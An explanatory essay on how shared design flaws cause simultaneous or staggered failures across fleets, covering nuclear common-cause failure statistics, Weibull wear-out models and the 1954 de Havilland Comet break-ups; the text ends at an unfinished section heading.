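# Simultaneous and staggered failures from a shared design flaw: how the timing of triggers sets the warning

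## Shared flaws, triggers and the warning window

Copies of a single design share its flaws, but they do not always fail together. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight three months apart, while in June 2025 Google Cloud servers around the world crashed within seconds of one another. Every copy carried the flaw in both cases, but the event that triggered it reached the two airliners months apart and the servers almost simultaneously.

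The timing of failures matters because early ones can warn the people responsible for the copies that still work. A *copy* here is one aircraft, one medical device, one installation of a program or one running instance of an AI model, and the *fleet* is all the copies in use at a given time. A *shared design flaw* is a fault present in every copy because the makers built the copies alike.

### A flaw and a trigger

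Shared flaws matter to nuclear engineers because a reactor's safety systems depend on redundancy. Several channels, or parallel sets of equipment, do the same job so that the others keep working if one breaks. In most plants the channels have the same design and run the same software, so a flaw in one is usually present in the others.

*Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency report on digital instruments and controls in nuclear plants, gives two conditions for a common cause failure. Several components must contain the same latent fault, and an event must trigger it. The fault does no harm unless it is triggered, and the same event doesn't affect equipment without the fault. When the event does trigger the fault, failure follows every time, so ten identical programs that receive the same triggering input will all fail.

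The shared flaw determines which copies can fail, and the *trigger* (the event or condition that turns the dormant flaw into a failure) determines when they do. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015), a review of the field's terminology from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, quotes an international standard for nuclear control systems on this point. According to the standard, components with the same latent fault may fail at random times or at the same time, depending on the kind of fault and what triggers it. The standard adds that software failures can look random, even though software does not wear out, because the conditions that activate the fault occur at random during operation.

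The IAEA sorts triggers into four kinds:

- Human actions. A technician follows a poor procedure, or works on the wrong channel, and puts the equipment into a state that nobody has analysed or tested.
- The history of inputs, which engineers call the signal trajectory. This covers everything that sensors and operators have fed into the system, plus the internal states it has passed through on the way. Once a system has passed its acceptance tests, the likeliest trigger is a history that no test included, such as a broken sensor sending readings that describe a physically impossible plant.
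- External events: earthquakes, heat, flooding, power surges, radio interference from a cordless phone.
- Dates and timing. The examples include 29 February, the switch to or from daylight saving time, and a processing cycle that overruns its slot.

This is a classification by origin, and it only partly predicts how a trigger will spread across a fleet. An earthquake shakes every cabinet in the building, but a failed air conditioner may overheat just one. A technician might recalibrate one channel a week or all four in an afternoon. The property that matters for warning is whether the trigger is a *shared trigger*, one that reaches many or all copies at about the same time, and most of the four kinds can go either way. (Dates are the clearest exception, at least for copies whose clocks agree.)

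People can sometimes change the timing of triggers. The IAEA considers avoiding common triggers as important as avoiding the faults themselves, partly because nobody can prove that a complex program is free of faults. One of its suggestions is a rule against changing settings in several channels at once. Any shared flaw remains, but the channels meet the new setting one after another, so the first can fail while the rest still run on the old one.

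Failures in older equipment seemed to be spaced out without any special effort. According to the IAEA, engineers assumed that if analogue protection systems failed through a shared cause, it would be a slow process such as corrosion or premature hardware wear. Slow processes leave time for inspection and replacement. The assumption looks a bit optimistic even for analogue systems, since floods and power surges can affect hardware of any generation. It does not hold for software, because a latent error can be present in every channel without visible deterioration and then make them all fail on the same input.

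### What counts as simultaneous

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more copies through one shared cause, close enough in time to defeat repair or backup. "Close enough" is the difficult part, and some of the official definitions collected by Wood and colleagues are rather vague about it. In the late 1980s, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority wrote of failures that are simultaneous "or near simultaneous", without saying how near.

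The IAEA uses a more precise test, treating failures as concurrent if the interval between them is "too short for repair or recovery measures to be taken". Channels that fail one after another for related reasons therefore also count as failing concurrently if the gaps were too short to fix anything.

On this definition, whether two failures are simultaneous depends on how the gap between them compares with the time people need to respond. Suppose two copies of a design fail an hour apart. If they are servers, and their operator can recognise the fault and switch off the faulty function everywhere within ten minutes, the failures are staggered, and the first gives enough warning to protect the rest of the fleet. If they are devices in patients' homes, and reaching the patients takes a week, the failures are effectively simultaneous. A fleet's owners can therefore turn simultaneous failures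 into staggered ones by responding faster, without changing the flaw or the trigger.

### The American timing factor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs a more mechanical method than this because its analysts use past failures to estimate how likely backup equipment is to fail together. They have to decide, across thousands of reports, whether to count two failures some hours apart as one shared event or as two unrelated ones.

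The coding rules in the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* weight each group of related failures by a timing factor. This factor depends on the *mission time*, the period for which a component has to work to do its job. For failures that are openly visible, such as a running pump that stops, the factor is 1.0 if the failures fall within one mission time of each other, 0.5 if the gap is up to two mission times, and 0.1 if it is up to three. If the gap is longer, analysts do not count the event as common-cause. The mission time is usually 24 hours, and the NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), keeps that figure as the standard assumption.

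In a simple example, two identical cooling pumps can each do the job alone. Pump A seizes at noon on Monday because of a badly designed bearing, and pump B, which has the same bearing, seizes later. Both pumps fail completely and nobody doubts the shared cause, so only the timing is in question. Analysts then weight two interpretations of the event, giving a weight equal to the timing factor to one double failure and the remainder to two separate single failures.

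These weights feed into a quantity called the alpha factor, which is the share of failure events that take out a given number of components. For a pair of pumps the one that matters is

$$\alpha_2 = \frac{n_2}{n_1 + n_2},$$

where $n_1$ is the count of lone failures and $n_2$ the count of double failures. If $Q$ is the total chance that a given pump fails when needed, the chance of losing both is roughly $(\alpha_1 Q)^2 + \alpha_2 Q$, where $\alpha_1 = 1 - \alpha_2$. The first term covers two independent failures and the second covers the shared cause. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the record already holds 20 lone failures and no double ones, and that $Q$ is 1 in 100.

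| Pump B seizes | Gap | Timing factor | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $\alpha_2$ | Chance of losing both pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 p.m. | 10 hours | 1.0 | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 5.7 in 10,000 |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 30 hours | 0.5 | 21 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| Wednesday, midnight | 60 hours | 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | 80 hours | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 in 10,000 |

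The bearing is equally bad in every row. Only the gap has changed, and the estimated chance of losing both pumps has fallen by a factor of almost six. (The effect is this large because the invented record is so short; one event would move a longer record much less.)

The steps are a convention, since nothing physical happens to a pump at hour 48. A more serious limitation is that the timing factor compares the gap between failures with the length of the mission, not with the time needed to respond. It addresses whether both pumps would have been down in the same emergency, but not whether anyone had time to learn from the first failure. If the pumps fail 20 hours apart and a mechanic could have replaced both bearings in two hours, the event still gets the full weight of 1.0, although by the IAEA's test there was time to act. If they fail four days apart and the flaw takes three weeks to trace,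 the event gets no weight, although the first failure came far too late to save the second pump. Mission length may well be the right standard for a reactor's backup pumps, but it generally isn't for a fleet of aircraft or programs, where the hope is to protect the remaining copies.

The American statistics also mostly concern redundant components within one system of one reactor, rather than a whole fleet. The NRC handbook reports a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, in which only about 10 percent involved similar components in different reactor units. The handbook infers that the coupling between units is weaker, and for now it tells analysts to multiply the usual cross-unit figures by 0.1. That may be right, but the analysts who compile the database code events unit by unit, so a flaw that surfaces in one unit this year and in another the next is fairly easy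 to miss. The handbook acknowledges limits in the data, and the NRC began a study in January 2025 to look for such events properly.

### Failures that nobody sees

All of this assumes that failures are noticed when they happen. But much safety equipment is on standby most of the time, and a standby pump can be broken for weeks before anyone tries to start it. The IAEA describes the same problem with software, where a system that freezes in its current state raises no alarm and operators find out only when a test or an accident requires it to act.

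Counting the hours between hidden failures is meaningless, because the records show when somebody found each failure, not when it happened. The NRC therefore has analysts count the successful tests between them. Suppose technicians test two standby pumps once a month. If they find that pump A has failed on 1 March and pump B on 3 March, they can learn very little from the two-day gap, since either pump may have failed at any point after its last successful test in February. Both could have been out of action for most of February. If pump B instead passes its tests in March and April and fails in May, the two successes are evidence that it was available for some time after pump A failed.

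Failures that occur at different times can also appear all at once if they stay hidden. *Estimation of specific Common Cause Factors for Digital I&C Modules* (Jockenhövel-Barttfeld, Abusharkh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ordinary simultaneous common-cause failures from non-simultaneous ones. In the second type, random hardware faults appear in different channels at different times, without a shared flaw, and stay undetected until all the channels are needed and none of them works. A shared flaw that disabled standby equipment piece by piece would have the same result, because the early failures would give no warning if nobody could see them. The remedy is frequent checking. The paper credits the self-monitoring of digital systems with catching a large fraction of hardware faults before they can accumulate.

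### The warning window

The *warning window* is the time between the first recognisable failure and the point at which a stated share of the fleet has failed. A silent failure of the kind just described, such as a dead pump, does not open the window until a test or a demand exposes it. The definition includes the share because the same fleet has a different window for each share. For example, if a tenth of 1,000 devices have failed 40 days after the first recognisable failure, and half after 200 days, the operator has 40 days to keep losses below a tenth but 200 days to save half the fleet.

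The warning window has to be compared with the *response time*, which runs from the first failure until the remaining copies are protected. In that time, somebody has to notice the failure, trace its cause, decide what to do and do it across the whole fleet. For the comparison to be valid, both periods must be measured from the first recognisable failure. With a response time of 60 days, the owners of the 1,000 devices would miss the first target and comfortably meet the second.

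*Grounding* a fleet means taking every copy out of use, or switching off the flawed function in every copy, until the flaw is fixed. This protects the fleet as soon as it takes effect, so the response time can end well before anyone has a repair, and sometimes before anyone fully understands the fault. People ground a fleet on suspicion when they judge that waiting for proof would use up the window.

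Whether there is a warning window depends on how the triggers reach the copies and whether the early failures are visible. People can still waste the window, most easily by treating the first failure as a one-off. The NRC handbook addresses a version of this mistake. After a component fails, plant staff often test its twin, find it working, and offer this as evidence that the two share no problem. Under the handbook, analysts may not reduce the estimated risk on those grounds. Even where a shared cause is possible, the chance that it has already disabled the second component is usually small, so the twin would probably work whether or not the two share a problem. Similarly, in a staggered failure, most of the fleet still works on the day of the first loss because most of the copies have not yet met the trigger.

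Some analysts do record these near misses. Jockenhövel-Barttfeld and colleagues, who work for the reactor company Framatome, reviewed the operating history of the company's digital safety platform up to the end of 2016. They found no actual common-cause failures in the two types of module they studied. Framatome has an interest in a clean record, so that result deserves some caution. They also counted "potential" common-cause failures, in which a single channel had failed but the cause and the trigger could have reached the others. Each of these is in effect a first failure with the warning window still open. The analysts acknowledge that it is hard to decide whether a failure has a shared cause, and they were working afterwards, with the root-cause investigations available. Someone who must decide during the window, after only the first failure, has much less evidence.

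## Calculating the warning window

The number of copies that fail between the first failure and the grounding depends on the number of copies $N$, the response time $R$, and how widely the triggers are spread in time. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a given copy has failed by time $t$. If each copy meets its trigger independently of the others, and the first failure comes at time $t_1$, the owners should expect

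$$(N-1)\,\frac{F(t_1+R)-F(t_1)}{1-F(t_1)}$$

further failures before the grounding takes effect. The fraction is the chance that a copy still working at $t_1$ fails during the response time, and $N-1$ copies are still working.

Now imagine a fleet of 1,000 copies that all entered service on the same day. The owners need 30 days to ground it. They notice every failure at once, and the grounding stops all further failures. (Both of these last assumptions are generous.)

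### Independent chance triggers

Suppose each copy meets its trigger at a constant rate $\lambda$, regardless of its age. A medical device that fails only when someone presses two buttons in a particular order would behave roughly like this. The chance of failure by time $t$ then follows the exponential distribution, $F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$.

A thousand copies meet triggers a thousand times as often as one copy does, so the first failure comes after $1/(N\lambda)$ on average. Copies that have survived so far are no closer to failing than new ones. This means that $t_1$ drops out of the general formula, and the expected number of further failures is

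$$(N-1)(1-e^{-\lambda R}).$$

If $\lambda$ is one failure per copy per 100 years, the first failure comes after about 37 days on average, and an average of 0.82 more follow in the next 30 days. The chance of no further failures in that time is 44 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 20 percent. Owners who took a whole year to respond would lose about ten more copies, and a tenth of the fleet would take more than ten years to fail, which is close to the best case for a shared design flaw.

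A larger fleet gets its warning sooner but loses more copies while its owners respond. With 100,000 copies and the same $\lambda$, the first failure comes after about nine hours, and 82 more follow within 30 days. The share lost during the response is about 0.08 percent in both cases.

Failures in a large fleet can also happen close together by chance. The 1,000-copy fleet has about ten failures a year, so two of them will happen within 24 hours of each other about once every four years. The NRC timing factor would give such a pair full weight, even though each copy had its own trigger. In a large fleet, two failures close together are therefore fairly weak evidence of a shared trigger.

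### Wear-out

Metal parts that crack under repeated loading do not fail at a constant rate. The risk is low at first and rises with age, and engineers usually describe it with the Weibull distribution,

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\eta)^\beta}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the *characteristic life*, the age by which 63 percent of the copies have failed. The higher the *shape* $\beta$, the more closely the lifetimes cluster. With $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to the chance case above.

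Aircraft engineers used to estimate a typical life from tests and divide it by a "scatter factor" of between 2 and 4 to get a safe life. Freudenthal (1975), in *Reliability Assessment of Aircraft Structures Based on Probabilistic Interpretation*, dismissed this as a "numbers game", because the age at which a fleet has its first failure depends on its size. In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 copies, if $\beta$ is 4 and engineers divide the characteristic life by four, they should expect about four copies to fail before the supposedly safe age. If they divide it by two, they should expect about 60. Freudenthal wanted designers to work from the expected time to the first failure in the fleet. He considered the average life operationally irrelevant, since about half the aircraft have failed by then.

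For copies of equal age, the average time to the first failure is

$$\eta\,N^{-1/\beta}\,\Gamma(1+1/\beta).$$

The last term, the gamma function, is only a small correction here (0.91 for $\beta = 4$ and 0.95 for $\beta = 10$). The other terms come from the expected number of failures by age $t$, which is close to $N(t/\eta)^\beta$ while few copies have failed. The first failure tends to arrive when that number is around one, at age $\eta N^{-1/\beta}$, and the second when it is around two. Because the number grows as a high power of age, it rises from one to two in a relatively short time. In a large fleet, the average gap between the first and second failures is $1/\beta$ of the average time to the first.

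So if the first failure comes after ten years, the second follows about two and a half years later when $\beta$ is 4, but only one year later when $\beta$ is 10. The next table compares the two cases for 1,000 copies from the point of view of someone who has just seen a first failure. Each characteristic life is set so that the first failure comes at ten years on average, and the counts start from that date.

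| | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic life | 62 years | 21 years |
| Average gap to the second failure | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Further failures within 30 days | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Further failures within 5 years | 2.7 | 34 |
| Time until a tenth of the fleet has failed | 25 years | 6.7 years |

With a 30-day response time, it hardly matters how much the lifetimes vary. Wear is slow, so owners who act promptly will probably lose no more copies either way. But grounding the fleet is expensive, and owners may prefer to keep it running while they redesign a part. Over five years, they would then lose about three copies if the lifetimes vary a lot and more than 30 if the lifetimes are nearly uniform.

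The comparison changes if both designs have the same characteristic life. With 30 years for each, the first failure comes at about 4.8 years when $\beta$ is 4 and at 14.3 years when $\beta$ is 10. The gap to the second failure is then slightly longer for the more uniform design (1.4 years against 1.2), because both failures happen later. Greater uniformity still shortens the time between the first failure and the loss of a tenth of the fleet, from 12 years to just under 10.

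Freudenthal's preliminary estimates of $\beta$ for aircraft metals were 4.0 for aluminium alloys, 3.0 for titanium and 2.5 to 3.5 for steel, depending on its strength. Lifetimes seemed to vary less in structures built for short service, such as fighter aircraft, so $\beta$ might be about 50 percent higher for them. A $\beta$ of 10 would therefore mean unusually uniform lifetimes for an airframe, though perhaps not for some other product.

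Two Embraer engineers, Rissardo and Chaves (2023), still use 4.0 as the typical shape value for aluminium in *On the Development of Statistical Knock-Down Factors for WFD Assessment*, but they also show how far a particular part can depart from it. Their example is an older set of fatigue tests on 31 notched aluminium specimens, with an estimated shape of 7.4 and a characteristic life of about 51,600 loading cycles. With those values, the formula gives a first failure at about 30,500 cycles and a second about 4,100 cycles later. In the tests, the first specimen broke at 30,926 cycles and the second 3,628 cycles later. More than half had broken by 48,055 cycles. The agreement between the formula and the tests is less impressive than it looks, because the shape and characteristic life were estimated from the same 31 specimens. With the standard shape of 4 and the same characteristic life, the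 formula would have given a first failure at about 19,800 cycles.

Rissardo and Chaves calculate that the test data would justify designing for a working life more than four times as long as the standard factors allow, partly because the specimens were so alike. But that similarity also makes the first failure less useful as a warning.

The owners generally don't know $\beta$ when they need it. In *Analysis of Three Approaches for Estimation of Uncorrected Fleet Risk*, Everdij, Smeltink and Roelen (2018) of the Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared methods of forecasting wear-out for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They explain that analysts with fewer than 20 failures normally assume a value for the shape parameter $\beta$, such as 4 for aluminium, and estimate only the characteristic life from the record. After a single failure, the value that most affects the length of the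 window is therefore an assumption.

The early part of the curve is also uncertain, because distributions that fit the middle of the data equally well can disagree about extremes such as the first failure in 1,000. An example from Rissardo and Chaves requires a 99 percent chance that none of 100 identical details fails. The Weibull distribution then allows a working life of 10 percent of the typical life, while the log-normal distribution, its main alternative, allows 30 percent. Freudenthal was also concerned that the simple Weibull formula permits failures from the first day, whereas fatigue damage needs time to build up. If no copy can fail before some minimum life, the first failure could come much closer to the bulk of the failures than the formula suggests, and the warning would be shorter.

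### A shared trigger

If one trigger reaches all 1,000 copies at the same time, they all fail at once. Response time then doesn't affect the loss, because owners who can ground the fleet in 30 seconds lose as many copies as owners who need 30 days. If the trigger reaches only some copies, the loss is the number it reaches.

The only numbers that still matter are how often the shared trigger occurs and how many copies are exposed when it does. Owners can influence both, but they must act before the first failure.

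### When both kinds of trigger exist

Many flaws can probably cause both staggered and simultaneous failures, since a trigger may reach one copy alone or every copy at once. Marshall and Olkin (1966) worked out the mathematics for this situation in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, modeling the triggers as shocks that arrive at random.

Their basic model has two components and three independent streams of fatal shocks. One stream hits only the first component, at rate $\lambda_1$. Another hits only the second, at rate $\lambda_2$. The last hits both, at rate $\lambda_{12}$. For the first component to survive past time $s$ and the second past time $t$, each must escape its own stream, and no joint shock may arrive before the later of the two times. The probability of this is

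$$P(X>s,\,Y>t) = e^{-\lambda_1 s-\lambda_2 t-\lambda_{12}\max(s,t)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two lifetimes. Unlike most models of continuous time, this one gives a real probability that both components fail at exactly the same instant, namely $\lambda_{12}/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_{12})$. Marshall and Olkin's examples include a jet engine that explodes and destroys its neighbour, and the loss of an essential input that both components need.

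The full model has a separate stream for every possible group of components, which would mean about $10^{301}$ streams for 1,000 copies. Modeling a fleet requires something simpler, such as a rate $\lambda$ at which each copy meets its own trigger and a rate $\mu$ at which a shared trigger hits every copy. Each copy then fails at whichever trigger comes first.

Suppose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both one per 100 years, and the owners replace whatever fails. Each kind of trigger then causes an average of ten failures a year. Individual triggers cause them one at a time, while the shared trigger causes 1,000 at once, on average once a century.

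In this fleet the first failure still comes after about 37 days, and the chance that it destroys the whole fleet is $\mu/(N\lambda+\mu)$, or about one in 1,000. For a fleet of two copies, the chance is one in three. The large fleet does better because it has more copies that may meet their own triggers and expose the flaw before the shared trigger arrives. If the owners recognise the flaw from the first isolated failure and ground the fleet 30 days later, the total chance that the shared trigger arrives before the grounding is about 0.18 percent.

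This is an advantage only if the isolated failures come from the same flaw and somebody traces them to it. The advantage also disappears as $\lambda$ falls, and if the flaw has no individual triggers, the first failure is the loss of the whole fleet.

### The beta factor and lethal shocks

Nuclear analysts have to estimate shared triggers from very few events, so they have tried to manage with as few unknowns as possible. The simplest method uses a single number, the *beta factor* (which has nothing to do with the Weibull $\beta$). This is the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes:

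$$\text{beta factor} = \frac{\text{rate of component failures from shared causes}}{\text{total rate of component failures}}.$$

In the fleet just described, the beta factor is one half. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988) attributes much of the beta factor's popularity to convenience. If there are no data on shared failures, analysts can ask experts for one number instead of several.

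The method treats every shared event as though it disabled the entire group. Suppose the records of the 1,000-copy fleet show 100 failures in ten years, 95 isolated and five together. The beta factor is then 5 percent. Each copy fails from all causes about once in 100 years, so the analyst calculates that a shared event destroys the whole fleet once in 2,000 years. The average annual loss is right, since five copies in ten years is the same rate as 1,000 copies in 2,000 years. But the timing is very different, and nothing in the record shows that a total loss is possible.

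Kelly and Hemphill of Los Alamos National Laboratory tested several estimation methods on simulated failure data for which they knew the true probabilities. They found the beta factor valid for pairs of components and adequate for groups of three, but increasingly pessimistic for larger groups. In some cases it overestimated the true probability by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to be wary of applying it to a fleet of thousands.

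The *binomial failure rate* model allows for partial losses. Shocks hit the whole group at some rate, and each component then fails independently with probability $p$. In the imaginary fleet, a shock with $p = 0.1$ would destroy about 100 copies at once and spare about 900. The owners could not have saved the 100, but that loss serves as a warning, and response time again affects whether they can protect the 900 before the next shock. If shocks come once a century, the chance of another within the 30-day response time is less than one in 1,000.

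A shock with a very small $p$ is harder to recognise. If $p$ is one in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that exactly one copy fails, and this would look just like an individual trigger.

The model has the opposite weakness to the beta factor. Because each component gets its own chance of surviving, the probability that a shock destroys all of them shrinks very quickly as the group grows. With $p = 0.5$, a shock disables four pumps out of four about 6 percent of the time, but for 1,000 copies the chance is effectively zero. Even with $p = 0.99$ it is only about one in 23,000. Corwin Atwood, who developed the method further after its introduction in 1977, found that it underestimated the probability of losing every component, even in the small groups found in reactors. Atwood therefore added *lethal shocks*, which disable everything, alongside the ordinary *non-lethal shocks*, from which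 each component may escape. If non-lethal shocks arrive at rate $\mu$ and lethal shocks at rate $\omega$, a group of $M$ components suffers a total loss at the rate

$$\mu p^M + \omega.$$

For a large fleet the first term is usually negligible, so $\omega$ accounts for nearly all the risk of total loss. But $\omega$ is also the hardest number to estimate, because most fleets have never had a lethal shock. In Kelly and Hemphill's simulations, the binomial methods performed best when shared failures were extremely rare, but they could underestimate the true probability when failures did not follow the assumed pattern. Owners of a new product have no failure record, so they must rely almost entirely on engineering judgement about what could affect every copy at once.

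### What a quiet year shows

A year without failures is much stronger evidence that individual triggers are rare than that a shared trigger is rare. If 1,000 copies run for a year, they provide 1,000 copy-years of evidence about individual triggers, because each copy had its own chance to fail. They provide only one year of evidence about a shared trigger, however many copies are running. Kelly and Hemphill account for this difference by dividing the number of independent failures by the number of components times the operating time, and the number of shared events by the operating time alone. After one year without failures, the owners can be 95 percent confident that individual triggers affect each copy less than once in about 330 years, but only that the shared trigger occurs less than about three times a year. Establishing the 330-year figure for the shared trigger would take 1,000 years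 without failures. Years without failures are also more common when triggers are shared. If each copy fails on average once in 100 years, the chance of a year with no failures is about one in 22,000 when all the triggers are individual and 99 percent when the only trigger is shared.

### Unequal ages, hidden failures and partly shared triggers

The wear-out formulas above assume that every copy has the same age, which is rare outside of laboratory tests. For mixed ages, the FAA's method, as Everdij and colleagues set it out, adds up the risk one aircraft at a time. With the response time as the period of interest, the expected number of further failures is

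$$\sum_i \frac{F(a_i+R)-F(a_i)}{1-F(a_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the present age of copy $i$ and the sum covers all the copies still working. (The FAA's version uses each aircraft's retirement age in place of $a_i+R$, because it measures the risk if nobody ever acts.)

Unequal ages usually lengthen the window. In the extreme case where every copy wears out at exactly 20 years, 1,000 copies that entered service on the same day would all fail on the same day. If the factory had instead delivered 50 a year for 20 years, they would fail at 50 a year, or about four in 30 days. Age also has to be measured by actual use, such as number of flights, because two aircraft delivered together may have flown very different amounts. The simple scaling with $N^{-1/\beta}$ fails if some copies work under heavier loads and so have shorter characteristic lives.

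A more serious problem is that the first failure may go unnoticed. Suppose owners recognise only one failure in ten as a result of the shared flaw. With chance triggers, they will lose ten copies on average by the time they recognise one, which takes about a year instead of 37 days. The failure rate stays the same, so the next 30 days are no worse than the 30 days after the first failure. With wear-out, the rate rises in the meantime. In the fleet with $\beta = 10$ and a first failure at ten years, the tenth failure comes at about 13 years. By then the fleet is losing about seven copies a year, up from 0.6 a year at the first failure.

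The FAA's method deals with part of this problem by choosing what counts as a failure. Most aircraft have not been inspected for a newly discovered crack, so nobody knows which of them have small ones. Leaving those aircraft out of the analysis would greatly overstate the risk. Analysts therefore define a failure as a crack large enough that it would cause an accident or an obvious malfunction. They can then treat every uninspected aircraft still flying as a survivor, because a crack that size would already have been noticed. If somebody has found a smaller crack in an aircraft, analysts adjust the aircraft's age to allow for the time the crack needs to grow to that size. This method works for structural damage that eventually becomes impossible to miss, but it would not help with a program that gives wrong answers without any visible sign.

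Finally, many triggers fall between fully shared and independent. Suppose a 30-day heatwave raises the failure rate of all 1,000 copies a hundredfold, from one per 100 years to one per year. The copies still fail one by one, but the first failure now comes about nine hours into the heatwave on average, and 79 copies fail by the end of the month. About nine more fail during the rest of the year, bringing the annual total to 88. An analyst who knew only that total and assumed a constant rate would expect about seven further failures during a 30-day response. But nearly nine in ten failures occur during the heatwave, so the owners will probably be responding then. If they take 30 days, they could lose ten times as many copies as the analyst expected. If they could ground the fleet within a day of the first failure, they would lose about three more.

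## Wear and chance conditions that reach copies one at a time

Every de Havilland Comet had the same weak points around its cabin windows, but each flight damaged only the aircraft that made it, and no single event affected the whole fleet at once. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers, and British investigators studied its failures in unusual detail. It is therefore one of the better-documented cases of a shared flaw that causes copies to wear out one at a time.

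### How the Comet wore out

Comets cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners of the time. To keep passengers comfortable, the cabin pressure had to be about 8¼ pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference roughly 50 percent greater than usual. The cabin skin stretched slightly as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down. Metal that easily carries a steady load can still break if the load is applied and removed often enough. Engineers call this fatigue, and it takes fewer repetitions when the stress is higher.

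The stress was highest at the corners of the windows and other openings. De Havilland's designers had calculated about 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. After the accidents, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, estimated 43,000 at the very edge, where the stress peaks and fatigue cracks start. That is about two-thirds of the stress that would break the alloy in a single loading. The *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) gives both figures, but the technical assessors to Lord Cohen, who led the inquiry, warned against comparing them directly because one is an average and the other a peak.

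The inquiry had four cabins to compare, two from lost aircraft and two from tests.

| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure | Previously loaded to twice the working pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | 900 | No |
| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | 1,290 | No |
| G-ALYU, tested in a water tank | 3,060 | No |
| De Havilland's own test section | about 18,000 | Yes |

(The Naples aircraft sank in water too deep for salvage, so Cohen inferred the cause of its loss from its similarity to the Elba accident.)

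The airframe tested in the tank had made 1,230 flights in service before engineers at Farnborough put it under water and simulated another 1,830. They used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The test left out engine vibration and some other loads, so Percy Walker, the head of structures at Farnborough, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might be equivalent to about 2,500 in the air.

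When a particular Comet would fail depended on how often it flew and how it had been built. The two lost aircraft had averaged roughly two pressurised flights a day in service, so every 100 flights of extra life would have postponed a failure by about seven weeks. Construction mattered because metal sheets of the same nominal thickness vary a little, and each rivet or bolt hole adds its own local stress. Cohen thought the crack in the Elba aircraft had probably started at a bolt hole near the corner of a window in the cabin roof, although a small manufacturing crack at the opposite corner was another possible origin.

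These small differences matter a lot when the general stress is high, and experience suggested that the lives of nominally identical structures would then vary by a factor of at least nine. The lives of the three cabins that had not been overloaded varied by a factor of 3.4, which Walker did not find surprising.

Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was less sure. He considered it improbable that two aircraft had failed after only about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. The Weibull distribution partly supports this objection. Engineers typically assume a shape of 4 for aluminium. With that shape and a characteristic life of 3,060 flights, a given cabin has about a 3 percent chance of failing by 1,290 flights and less than a 1 percent chance by 900. However, a ninefold range of lives implies a lower shape. If that range covers the middle 98 percent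 of cabins, the shape is about 2.8 and the chances rise to about 9 and 3 percent. The tank airframe may also have been unusually strong, and as Cohen pointed out, a single test can't show where in the range a specimen lies. Tye could not suggest any cause that the investigators had overlooked.

### Three losses

The first Comet to break up in passenger service was G-ALYV, which crashed in a violent storm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry reported 24 days later and blamed structural failure, caused either by severe gusts or by the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft.

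Some doubt remains about whether the Calcutta accident was the first fatigue failure. The FAA's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* lists it as the first of three structural break-ups, although the official cause has never changed. Cohen saw no sufficient reason to question the Indian verdict. If fatigue did contribute, the warning window opened 253 days before the Elba accident, and nobody noticed because the storm alone was enough to explain the break-up. The Indian court did recommend a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first.

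On 10 January 1954, the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London and broke up near Elba as it climbed through about 27,000 feet. All 35 people on board died. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), responded about as quickly as could be expected, suspending its normal Comet passenger services the next day even though the government had not withdrawn the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

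BOAC then set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, under the airline's deputy operations director, Charles Abell. The committee did not know what had happened, so it tried to deal with every possible cause. It looked at vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, metal fatigue, loss of cabin pressure and engine fires, and ordered many modifications. One was armour plate around the turbines, although no turbine blade had ever failed. The members thought fire was the most likely cause.

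The committee did consider fatigue, but mainly in the wings. A prototype's wing had recently cracked in a test at Farnborough, and Abell explained to the inquiry that gusts load a wing far more often than pressure changes load a cabin. That is true, but fatigue also depends on how much damage each loading does, and each loading of the Comet's cabin did much more than the committee realised.

The modifications gave everybody a reason to resume flights. Sir Frederick Bowhill, chairman of the Air Safety Board, told the minister on 5 March that no cause had been found for the Elba accident and that a cause common to Elba and Calcutta could not be ruled out. He still recommended returning to normal service because "everything humanly possible has been done". Comet passenger flights resumed on 23 March. By then the navy had recovered the engines, the centre of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage,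 but much of the cabin was still on the seabed.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY broke up near Naples on a flight from Rome to Cairo, close to the top of its climb. All 21 people on board died.

BOAC suspended its Comet services again that night. Some accounts say the government withdrew the certificate on 9 April, and others say 12 April. Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister, Alan Lennox-Boyd, spoke about the accident in the House of Commons on 9 April without mentioning the certificate. It also shows that a junior minister, John Profumo, told the House on 12 April that Lennox-Boyd "has withdrawn" it. The RAF Museum's chronology, *British Civil Aviation in 1954*, dates the withdrawal to 9 April. Lennox-Boyd therefore most likely withdrew the certificate on 9 April, after speaking in the House, and Parliament heard about it on 12 April.

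### Eighty-eight days

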